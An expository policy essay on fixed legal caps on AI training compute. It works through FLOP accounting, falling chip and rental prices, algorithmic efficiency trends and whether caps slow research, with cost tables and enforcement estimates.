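# Fixed limits on AI training compute when compute keeps getting cheaper

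## What a cap counted in operations limits

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much arithmetic anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence model. To produce a model, a computer works through a large body of data, usually text, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model predicts the data well. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and the total number of operations is the model's training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of about four each year since 2010. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so people who worry about dangerous AI have proposed forbidding runs above a certain size.

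A cap counted in operations is a fixed number, but the price of an operation falls as chips improve. Organisations that could not afford the largest legal run when the rule began can therefore afford it some years later. Whoever writes a cap has to decide whether to lower, keep or raise the number over time, and the answer depends in large part on what the number counts.

### Operations and speed

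The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations that a chip or a cluster of chips performs in a second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. A cap on training compute limits the total, so it treats a slow cluster that runs for a year the same as a fast one that runs for a week if both perform the same number of operations.

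Analysts usually estimate training compute in one of two ways. One uses the model's number of parameters and the amount of text it trains on, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter, two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or about 10^24, operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula then counts only those.

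The other way to count operations is to multiply the number of chips by the rated speed of each, their utilisation and the time they run. Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip reaches in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for AI, is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second, so they reach 10^24 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

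Estimates that leave out utilisation can be badly wrong. Heim and Koessler give the simplified example of one Nvidia A100, an older chip, that runs for a week at 312 trillion operations a second and performs 1.9 × 10^20 in all. A real A100 would perform far fewer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, made a similar calculation in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It estimated that 16 H100s would take 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. That implies about 990 trillion operations a second for each chip, which is the H100's full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic or half its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the same chips would need five years.

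### Caps and reporting thresholds

A law can use a number of operations as a cap, which forbids any training run above it, or as a reporting threshold, which allows the run but attaches duties such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. Current AI laws use compute only for reporting thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a company whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but it may train as large a model as it likes. Caps exist only in proposals such as MIRI's draft treaty, which would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and wait for approval.

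A cap needs a more accurate measure of risk than a reporting threshold does. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks. They still defend thresholds as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, after which tests of the model can determine what safeguards it needs. When the filter catches a harmless model, the developer wastes some money on tests, but a cap would prevent the model from being built, so nobody would learn that it was harmless. The legal literature mostly defends compute thresholds as filters, and that case doesn't extend to caps without further argument.

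Falling prices also affect reporting thresholds and caps differently. As compute gets cheaper, more developers cross a reporting threshold. Heim and Koessler count this as a reason to raise the threshold, because small firms would otherwise bear duties meant for rich ones and regulators would have more firms to oversee. A cap forbids developers from exceeding it, but more of them can afford to train the largest model it allows. Whether this is a reason to move the cap depends on how dangerous that model is.

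### Why drafters count operations

Drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do. MIRI says this explicitly, but uses FLOP instead because nobody knows a model's capabilities until the model exists, and by then it may be impossible to contain. A developer can calculate the number of operations in advance from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens, and so is unlikely to cross a limit by accident. An outsider can check the figure afterwards. For example, a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can confirm the total without learning anything about the model's design.

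The count is also a rough guide to capabilities. Researchers have found that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as its training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. The abilities that lawmakers care about emerge less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early, smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The scaling laws also assume fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, as MIRI points out, and both keep improving. Nobody can yet say how many operations it takes to produce a dangerous ability. MIRI describes its own figure of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty begins.

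Operations track cost fairly well, and a cap in dollars would be easier to explain, but it would allow some companies more computing than others. Google designs its own chips and gets them from manufacturing partners at close to cost, while most other companies pay Nvidia's profit margin. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought almost six times the rated performance of a dollar spent on an Nvidia H100. A dollar cap would therefore let Google train a much larger model than a competitor with the same budget and Nvidia's chips. It would also automatically allow more operations whenever chips got cheaper.

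### The falling price of an operation

Hardware price-performance is the number of operations that a dollar buys. The most widely used estimate in 2025, from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), was that it improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Epoch AI started with the release prices of leading data-centre chips, added each chip's share of its server's cost, and then adjusted for inflation.

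The newest estimate is higher. Epoch AI finds that the performance buyers got per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, so a chip counts in proportion to its sales. Because the two estimates differ in method as well as in period, the gap between them doesn't show that progress has sped up.

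The growth was also uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. Someone drafting a treaty in the summer of 2024 could have concluded from the previous 18 months that computing had almost stopped getting cheaper. The series also has weaknesses. It uses the speeds on the chips' specification sheets and the price of the chip alone, without the server. It also lists Google's and Amazon's chips at what they cost those companies, which makes them look like better value than they are.

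A newcomer who wants to do one large training run would probably rent chips from a cloud company rather than buy them, and rents have recently risen. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, whose company Silicon Data publishes price indices for computing, recalls that rents fell for all chips in what was apparently 2025, then rose by 15 to 20% from January. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a one-year H100 contract rose from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Most people in the trade had expected the H100's rent to fall, because the newer Blackwell chips perform an operation much more cheaply. But demand for AI outran the supply of both chips, and a jump in memory prices made new servers more expensive.

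Rents kept rising. An H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up 22% in a month, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn in the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The B200, a newer Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75, about twice as much, and is somewhat more than twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so switching to it reduced the cost per operation only slightly.

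The trend since then is less clear. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. But on 5 December, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch story, still put the indices well above their September levels. On Ornn's index, the price of a B200 had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months. A second index showed a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62. Ornn's head of markets spoke of a single slight dip, after a ban on remote access to advanced chips. If a lasting fall has begun, it had not undone the year's increase by early December.

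The run of 10^24 operations on a thousand H100s takes about 700,000 chip-hours. Renting the chips would have cost about $1.2 million at the contract price of October 2025, $1.6 million in March 2026 and $2.3 million at the hourly price of September. Part of the last increase may come from the change of index and the shorter rental. Even so, renting chips for the largest run that MIRI's cap would allow became more expensive for most of a year. Rents depend on demand for chips as well as their performance, so a shortage can temporarily hide the long-run fall in the price of compute, and a glut can exaggerate it.

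The price of using AI is a poor guide to the price of an operation. Token prices, which users pay for a model's output, fell sharply in 2026 while rents climbed. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Over a longer period, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given score on advanced benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten a year. It attributes this to a combination of market forces, better algorithms and better hardware, of which only the last concerns the price of an operation.

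### Number formats and counting rules

Some of the gain in price-performance comes from less precise arithmetic. A chip can store a number in 32 binary digits, or bits, which is enough for about seven decimal places, or in 16, 8 or even 4. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory traffic, and halving their length typically doubles a chip's speed. Training tolerates the lost precision well. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* measures the 2.3-year doubling within one format and notes that new formats, along with the circuits built for them, brought further gains. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves out those gains because it uses 32-bit arithmetic throughout to keep old and new chips comparable.

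Suppose a developer moves a planned run from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and changes nothing else. The run still takes six operations per parameter per token, so under a plain count it is exactly as close to the cap as before, though it may cost about half as much. Epoch AI's newest series instead multiplies each operation by the number of bits in its format, a method familiar from American export rules for chips. Under a cap that used this method, the 8-bit run would count for half as much, and the developer could double the training data and still be within the law. This weighting is fair if an 8-bit operation adds half as much to the model as a 16-bit one, but it creates a loophole where 8-bit training gives nearly as good a model.

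Heim and Koessler prefer the general term "operations" because training could one day move from floating-point numbers to integers. A cap that named only floating-point operations would not cover integer training.

There is also no agreed standard for which operations belong to a training run. Most estimates cover only the final large pre-training run and leave out the trial runs before it and the refinement after it. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and even the production of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out, arguing that it usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training and that other companies repeat it many times on the same model. The 1% figure dates from 2024, and developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The same paper also cites estimates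 that refinement after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Leaving refinement out is acceptable if a regulator only needs to decide which models to examine. Under a cap, it would let developers build a much stronger model with little extra compute, so MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

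Algorithmic efficiency is how capable a model can become with a given number of training operations. It rises when researchers find better training methods, model designs or ways of choosing data, even if chips don't get cheaper.

Algorithmic progress is a separate trend from hardware price-performance. If only chips improved, a run of 10^24 operations would produce the same model in ten years as it does now, but for less money, so many more people could afford one. If only algorithms improved, the run would cost the same as it does now but produce a stronger model. A cap fixes the maximum number of operations, so better algorithms and data can raise the best legal model above its present level, but better chips cannot.

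## A cap of 10^24 operations followed for ten years

Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and nobody changes the limit for ten years. Cheaper chips would help the leading developers little and smaller groups a great deal, and they would make the law harder to enforce. The size of each effect depends on how money, operations and performance are related.

### From money to performance

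Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. A developer first turns money into operations by paying for chips, and then turns the operations into an AI model with a certain performance. If i is the investment in dollars, b the budget in operations and p the performance, then

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b).

The function f_h stands for hardware price-performance and f_a for algorithmic efficiency. Together they give p = f_a(f_h(i)), the performance p that a sum of money i buys. Both functions rise over time.

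Performance here means a direct measurement, such as a language model's average error in predicting text. A capability is the ability to solve a real-world problem, such as writing working code. Capabilities can appear abruptly as performance improves.

Rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that training a model to a given performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys higher performance each year. The access effect has been large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing for GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

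Without a cap, the access effect doesn't remove the leaders' advantage. Pilz and colleagues imagine a company that spends heavily to build the best models, a smaller firm and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the big company reaches that capability first, then the smaller firm, and eventually the individual. By then the big company has a much better model, because the same improvements helped it too.

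This order matters for safety. The biggest spenders will usually encounter a dangerous capability first, and they could use the time before others can reproduce it to build defences. For example, they could have their own models look for security holes that weaker models might later exploit. A head start helps less where attack is much easier than defence, as Pilz and colleagues think may be true of biotechnology.

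The simplest form of the model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, but the leaders have spent more every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, which widens the gap between the leaders and everyone else.

The gap between the leaders and everyone else closes if performance has a ceiling, a level beyond which further improvement is impossible or useless. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more on them barely improves them. As compute gets cheaper, the leaders gain less and less because they are already near the ceiling, while the others can afford better performance and catch up.

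### The cap as a ceiling on operations

A legal cap adds one condition to this model. If the cap is C, a developer who obeys the law can use f_h(i) operations or C, whichever is smaller:

p = f_a(min(f_h(i), C)).

Under a cap of C operations, spending beyond a certain amount buys no more legal training. That amount is C divided by the number of operations a dollar buys, so it falls as chips get cheaper.

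The largest developers could afford far more than 10^24 operations on the first day of the cap. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, more than a hundred times the present cost of 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At half its rated speed, it would perform 10^24 operations in about 11 minutes. Better chips would save its owner a little money on each run, but they wouldn't improve the best model the owner is allowed to train.

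A group with $100,000 to spend can afford about an eighth of the cap today. It will reach the cap in eight years if hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, or in six if price-performance doubles every two years. From then on, the group can train as large a model as OpenAI legally can.

This ceiling rises as algorithms improve, unlike the ones Pilz and colleagues describe. The best legal model would therefore get stronger while more groups became able to train it.

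The cap would also shorten the leaders' head start. At present they can reach a new capability years before others by spending more. Under the cap, a new capability would often come from a better algorithm, and anyone who knew the algorithm and could pay for 10^24 operations could use it at once. How much warning society gets before a capability spreads would depend largely on how long the algorithm stays secret. It could stay secret for a while, since leading companies have become secretive about their methods. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

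Leaders would have another advantage after training. A cap on training doesn't limit how many copies of a finished model a company runs, so a company with a million chips could still run far more copies for defence than a small group could run for an attack.

### The cost of the largest legal run

An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. At half that speed, 10^24 operations take roughly 280,000 H100-hours. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they take about 700,000 H100-hours. This 2.5-fold difference is equivalent to about three and a half years of progress at 1.3 times a year. The calculations below use 280,000 H100-hours, because someone who wants to train a model cheaply would choose 8-bit arithmetic if it works well enough.

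An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price the run costs about $830,000. The newer B200 was somewhat more than twice as fast but cost more than three times as much, at $9.52 an hour, so operations were cheaper on the H100.

Measures of the H100 rental price differ. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave an average of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals from specialist cloud companies and a median advertised price of $3.53. At these prices, the run would cost $770,000 and $990,000 respectively. The differences are small compared with how much ten years of cheaper hardware would reduce the cost.

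How fast hardware will improve is much less certain. The table uses the older estimate of 1.3 times a year, a doubling every two years, and the newest estimate of 1.49 times a year. The middle rate is close to the doubling time of 2.07 years that Epoch AI once found for machine-learning chips. Costs start at $830,000 in 2026 and are in 2026 dollars. The last column shows how large a run the same $830,000 would buy in 2036.

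| Growth in price-performance | Cost of 10^24 operations in 2031 | Cost of 10^24 operations in 2036 | Operations for $830,000 in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times a year | $220,000 (3.7 times cheaper) | $60,000 (13.8 times cheaper) | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Doubling every two years | $150,000 (5.7 times cheaper) | $26,000 (32 times cheaper) | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 1.49 times a year | $110,000 (7.3 times cheaper) | $15,000 (54 times cheaper) | 5.4 × 10^25 |

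Recent data support the faster rates. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, with the GB300, which went on sale in 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times the performance. Doubling every two years would give a 32-fold gain in ten years, slightly less than this gain over nine. However, the comparison covers only one maker's chips and weights each operation by the number of bits it handles.

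Rents also fell quickly until mid-2025. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the average H100 rent falling from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. At those rents, the cost of the run would have fallen from about $1.9 million to $780,000. Rents then stopped falling, so anyone who expected smaller groups to be able to afford a run at the cap on a fixed timetable would have been wrong for more than a year.

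These figures cover only the final training run. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the final run of a leading model at tens of millions of dollars and the full cost, including earlier runs and experiments, at around $100 million. A newcomer to training might also need several attempts. Many of those costs would fall with the price of chips, but wages wouldn't, so by 2036 a small team's salaries could easily exceed the cost of the computing.

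### A cap in dollars

A legislature could try to avoid the problem by capping the spending on a training run instead of the number of operations. Suppose it sets the limit at $830,000, which buys 10^24 operations today. In 2036 a run that breaks the limit would still cost at least $830,000, so cheaper chips would not increase the number of actors who could afford to break it.

The drawback is that the largest legal run would grow every year. Even at 1.3 times a year, it would pass 10^25 operations within nine years, and at 1.49 times a year it would do so within six. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-4 was the first model trained with that many operations, and with the algorithms of the 2030s the same number would produce a much stronger model.

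Leaders and smaller groups would also fare differently than under a cap on operations. The leaders would again see the performance effect, because every improvement in their chips would let them train a larger model. A group with $100,000 to spend would never catch up, because it could only ever afford an eighth of the legal maximum.

If the law doesn't adjust its dollar limit for inflation, the limit slowly shrinks in real terms. That would barely slow the growth of legal runs. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose 45% a year before adjusting for inflation and 49% after.

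### How many could break the cap

Enforcers care about how many people and organisations could perform a forbidden run. Nobody has a good count, but we can estimate how the number might change by assuming that the number of actors who could spend at least x dollars on such a run is proportional to x^(−a), where a is positive. If a is 1, ten times as many actors can spend at least $10,000 as can spend at least $100,000. When the price of a run falls by a factor of d, the number of possible violators grows by a factor of d^a.

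This calculation is an illustration, and there is no good evidence for any particular value of a. With a = 1, the pool grows as fast as the price falls. If 1,000 groups could afford to break a fixed cap in 2026, 13,800 could in 2036 if price-performance grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, and 32,000 could if it doubled every two years. With a = 0.5, those numbers would be 3,700 and 5,700. With a = 1.5, they would be 51,000 and 181,000. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size, and an enforcement agency couldn't use the calculation to plan its staff.

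Training a model also takes more than money. Pilz and colleagues note that large training runs are difficult to engineer and need talented researchers. Most people who could find $60,000 have neither the skill nor any wish to break the law. But one violator may be enough to defeat the cap. If a group trains a forbidden model and publishes its parameters, others can copy it without paying for the training, and nobody can take it back.

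Someone who wanted to hide a run would probably avoid renting from a cloud company that might report it. Thirty-two H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a year at half their rated 8-bit speed. At the $26,000 per chip that Epoch AI gives for 2025, they would cost about $830,000 before servers and electricity, roughly as much as renting the same computing time. The buyer would then own the chips and could do another run for little more than the price of electricity. Inspectors might not be able to find 32 chips, and cheaper hardware would let the violator buy fewer.

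### Constant capability and constant enforcement

A legislature that wants to preserve the cap's effect over time has to decide which effect to preserve. It might want to keep the best legal model from becoming more capable, or to keep the number of possible violators from growing. These two aims require changing the cap in opposite directions.

The reason is easiest to see with effective compute, the number of operations that the algorithms of a chosen starting year would have needed to produce the same model. Let A be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency has improved since the start, and H the factor by which hardware price-performance has improved. Then

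effective compute of the largest legal run = C × A

and

cost of the smallest violation = (C ÷ H) × the original price of an operation.

C has to fall as fast as A rises to keep the best legal model at the same level, but it has to rise as fast as H to keep the cost of a violation, and so the pool of possible violators, the same. No cap can meet both goals unless algorithms and hardware both stop improving.

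Suppose algorithmic efficiency (A) triples every year and hardware price-performance (H) improves by a factor of 1.3 a year. After five years, A has grown by a factor of 243 and H by a factor of 3.7.

| Policy | Cap after five years | Effective compute of the largest legal run | Cost of the smallest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap 1.3 times a year | 3.7 × 10^24 | 900 times higher | $830,000 (unchanged) |
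| Leave the cap alone | 10^24 | 243 times higher | $220,000 (3.7 times lower) |
| Lower the cap 3 times a year | 4.1 × 10^21 | Unchanged | About $900 (900 times lower) |

The growth in effective compute multiplied by the fall in the cost of a violation is about 900 under every policy. This product equals A × H, the combined progress of algorithms and chips, which doesn't depend on the cap. A cap that fell by less than a factor of three a year would give results between those in the last two rows.

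The lowest cap in the table would be very hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s, which by MIRI's estimate need two years for 10^24 operations, would reach 4.1 × 10^21 in three days. With a = 1, the pool of possible violators would have grown 900-fold, although the formula means little at $900, which a large share of adults in rich countries could pay. After ten years the cap would be 1.7 × 10^19 operations, and a violation would cost about a dollar. That cap is lower than the 10^20 operations that Pilz and colleagues give for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Without exemptions, it would affect a good deal of ordinary science.

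Better algorithms and cheaper chips make dangerous models cheaper whether or not the legislature lowers the cap, provided that the cap itself doesn't slow progress. A model that needs 10^25 operations with today's algorithms costs about $8.3 million. In five years it would need only 4.1 × 10^22 operations and cost about $9,200. If the cap is still 10^24 by then, the model will be legal, and anyone with $9,200 and the necessary skill may train it openly. Lowering the cap to 4.1 × 10^21 would keep the model illegal, but the authorities would have to stop everyone who can afford it.

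A fixed cap therefore limits the number of possible violators partly by making more powerful models legal. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous those models are. If 10^24 operations are never enough to produce anything very harmful, a fixed cap is much easier to police and sacrifices little safety. If models become dangerous just above the level that 10^24 operations can produce today, a fixed cap will soon allow dangerous models. Effective compute isn't enough to determine which case holds, because returns usually diminish and a 243-fold increase doesn't make a model 243 times more capable.

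### The forecast of a thousandfold fall

Scharre reached a similar number in 2024, projecting from the trends of the time that the cost of training a model at any given level of capability would fall by a factor of about 1,000 within five years. Scharre estimated that the algorithmic efficiency of large language models doubled every eight to nine months, slightly slower than a factor of three a year. Doubling every eight months gives seven and a half doublings in five years. Hardware price-performance that doubles every two years adds two and a half more, for a total of ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024.

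This is close to the 900-fold fall in the cost of breaking a cap that the legislature lowers by a factor of three each year. The two figures are close because breaking a cap that follows a constant level of capability always costs as much as reaching that capability. Breaking a fixed cap always takes 10^24 operations, so it gets cheaper only as hardware prices fall, not as algorithms improve.

The five-year forecast runs to March 2029, so it is too early to say whether it was right. The hardware part has held up fairly well. According to SemiAnalysis, the average H100 rent roughly halved from $5.78 in early 2024 to $2.80 in March 2026, though it has since stopped falling. The price-performance of newly sold chips has improved somewhat faster than that. Algorithmic improvements account for far more of the predicted thousandfold fall, but they are harder to check because the companies with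 the best methods publish little about them. Scharre warned that capabilities would spread more slowly if algorithmic improvements became less widely available.

Scharre also considered countries that American export controls cut off from better chips. By 2027 they might pay about ten times as much for a given training run, yet Scharre expected them to reproduce the leaders' models only two to three years later, as long as better algorithms remained widely available. The same reasoning applies to an agreement that stops both chip progress and large training runs. If the price of an operation never fell again, breaking a fixed cap would still cost $830,000. But if the cap fell by a factor of three each year to match better algorithms, breaking it would cost only about $3,400 after five years.

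## Whether a cap slows the research that weakens it

The calculations so far assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year regardless of the cap. But researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. They try an idea on small models, compare it with the old method and test it on larger models if it looks good. A cap that prevented these experiments would slow the progress that weakens it, so legislators wouldn't have to lower it as fast.

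### The computing behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing this research has taken. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both companies had published detailed accounts of their models' training. The list includes the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and ways to split text into tokens, remove duplicate text and spread a training run over many chips.

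For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train each model for the original paper, added up the results, and recorded the combined speed of the chips used. The inventors of the transformer, for example, used one machine with eight P100s and about 4 × 10^19 operations in total. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat all their experiments in 28 hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can find out whether the result is as good without training a whole model. Some still need many chips at once. One team used hardware about as fast as 480 H100s to test a method for splitting a model across machines.

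Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, requirements roughly doubled each year. The number of operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.14. Barnett estimates that hardware price-performance grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various limits. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

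MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations would not have ruled out any of the innovations in Barnett's table. The one that used the most compute, a way of training models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10^23. Barnett's limits are also stricter because they apply to everything a researcher computes in a given period, while MIRI's cap applies to each training run separately. If the trend continues, the median innovation that requires a non-negligible amount of compute will take 10^24 operations in 2028. A cap of that size on total compute would then start to restrict research, but researchers under a limit on each run could still do the work in many smaller runs.

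### Ideas that need a large test

The result for eight H100s is weaker than it looks because Barnett's table gives the hardware speed for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of those 23, 14 needed no more than eight H100s. Of the 13 with no speed given, ten took more than 10^22 operations. One of these, DeepSeek's method for reducing a model's memory use, took 1.56 × 10^23, which would keep eight H100s busy for a year and a half at 40% utilisation. If all ten exceeded the hardware limit, at most 17 of the 36 innovations would have been possible under it.

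The operation counts have errors in both directions. Papers rarely report failed experiments, so finding the innovations took more compute than the counts show. But researchers with little compute would use it more carefully, so they might need less than was counted. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that suit small models.

It is harder to say whether anyone would have trusted these ideas without a large test. Barnett mostly counts the compute used in the paper that introduced an idea, and checking that the idea still works at scale often takes much more. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good in small models and then disappoint in large ones. The 36 innovations are the ones that worked at scale. Researchers limited to small models might have found all of them but been unable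 to tell them apart from the ideas that fail in large models.

This objection is strong against a limit at the level of GPT-2, but much weaker against a cap of 10^24 operations on each training run. Nobody could use an idea in a run larger than the cap, so no test of an idea would need more than 10^24 operations. The leading companies could run many tests of that size, and a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could do more than 100 a day. MIRI's draft would let regulators ration the tests by withholding approval, and it would also ban some of the research itself.

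### Measured rates of progress

The usual figure of three times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known errors on standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more valuable every year. If L is the model's error, N its number of parameters, D the number of tokens and Y the year of publication, then

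L = A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D_eff^β,

where N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀)).

Y₀ is a reference year, and the other constants come from the fit. N_eff and D_eff are the numbers of parameters and tokens that a developer would have needed in that year to get the same error. According to the fit, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is slightly less than a threefold improvement a year. A later calculation with updated data gave a wider interval, an improvement of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

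Newer estimates are mostly higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each level of capability, Scher found the smallest training run that had reached it by each date and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, now also gives a higher estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is 10-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

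Scher's method is sensitive to individual models. At one level of capability it gives a rate of about 30,000 times a year, because the first model to reach that level, Grok 3, took an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less. Algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Still, when Scher removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model from the data, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

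The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training. Scher's benchmark scores include gains from post-training, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers, but the compute figures generally leave out post-training compute. Scher thinks this was under 10% of the pre-training compute for most of the models. Recent models may also do well on benchmarks because developers trained them for those tests.

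Scher also measures how fast others catch up with an existing capability, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

Better data explains another part of the gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. At the largest budget, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they gave an improvement of only 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han offer several reasons why this is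 lower than three times a year. Some improvements may only help large models, and the experiment used fairly easy tests and left out artificial training data and better ways of splitting text into tokens.

### Gains that depend on scale

The proportion of compute an algorithm saves can vary with the size of the training run. Suppose an old algorithm uses C operations and a new one gets the same performance with C ÷ f(C). If f(C) is always 3, every developer needs a third as much compute as before. If f(C) grows with C, large developers save a greater proportion than small ones.

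Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested both kinds of improvement on small language models of two sizes. The improvements they expected to work at any scale together made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. Those they expected to need scale made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. The researchers class the transformer as an advance that needs scale, along with mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token.

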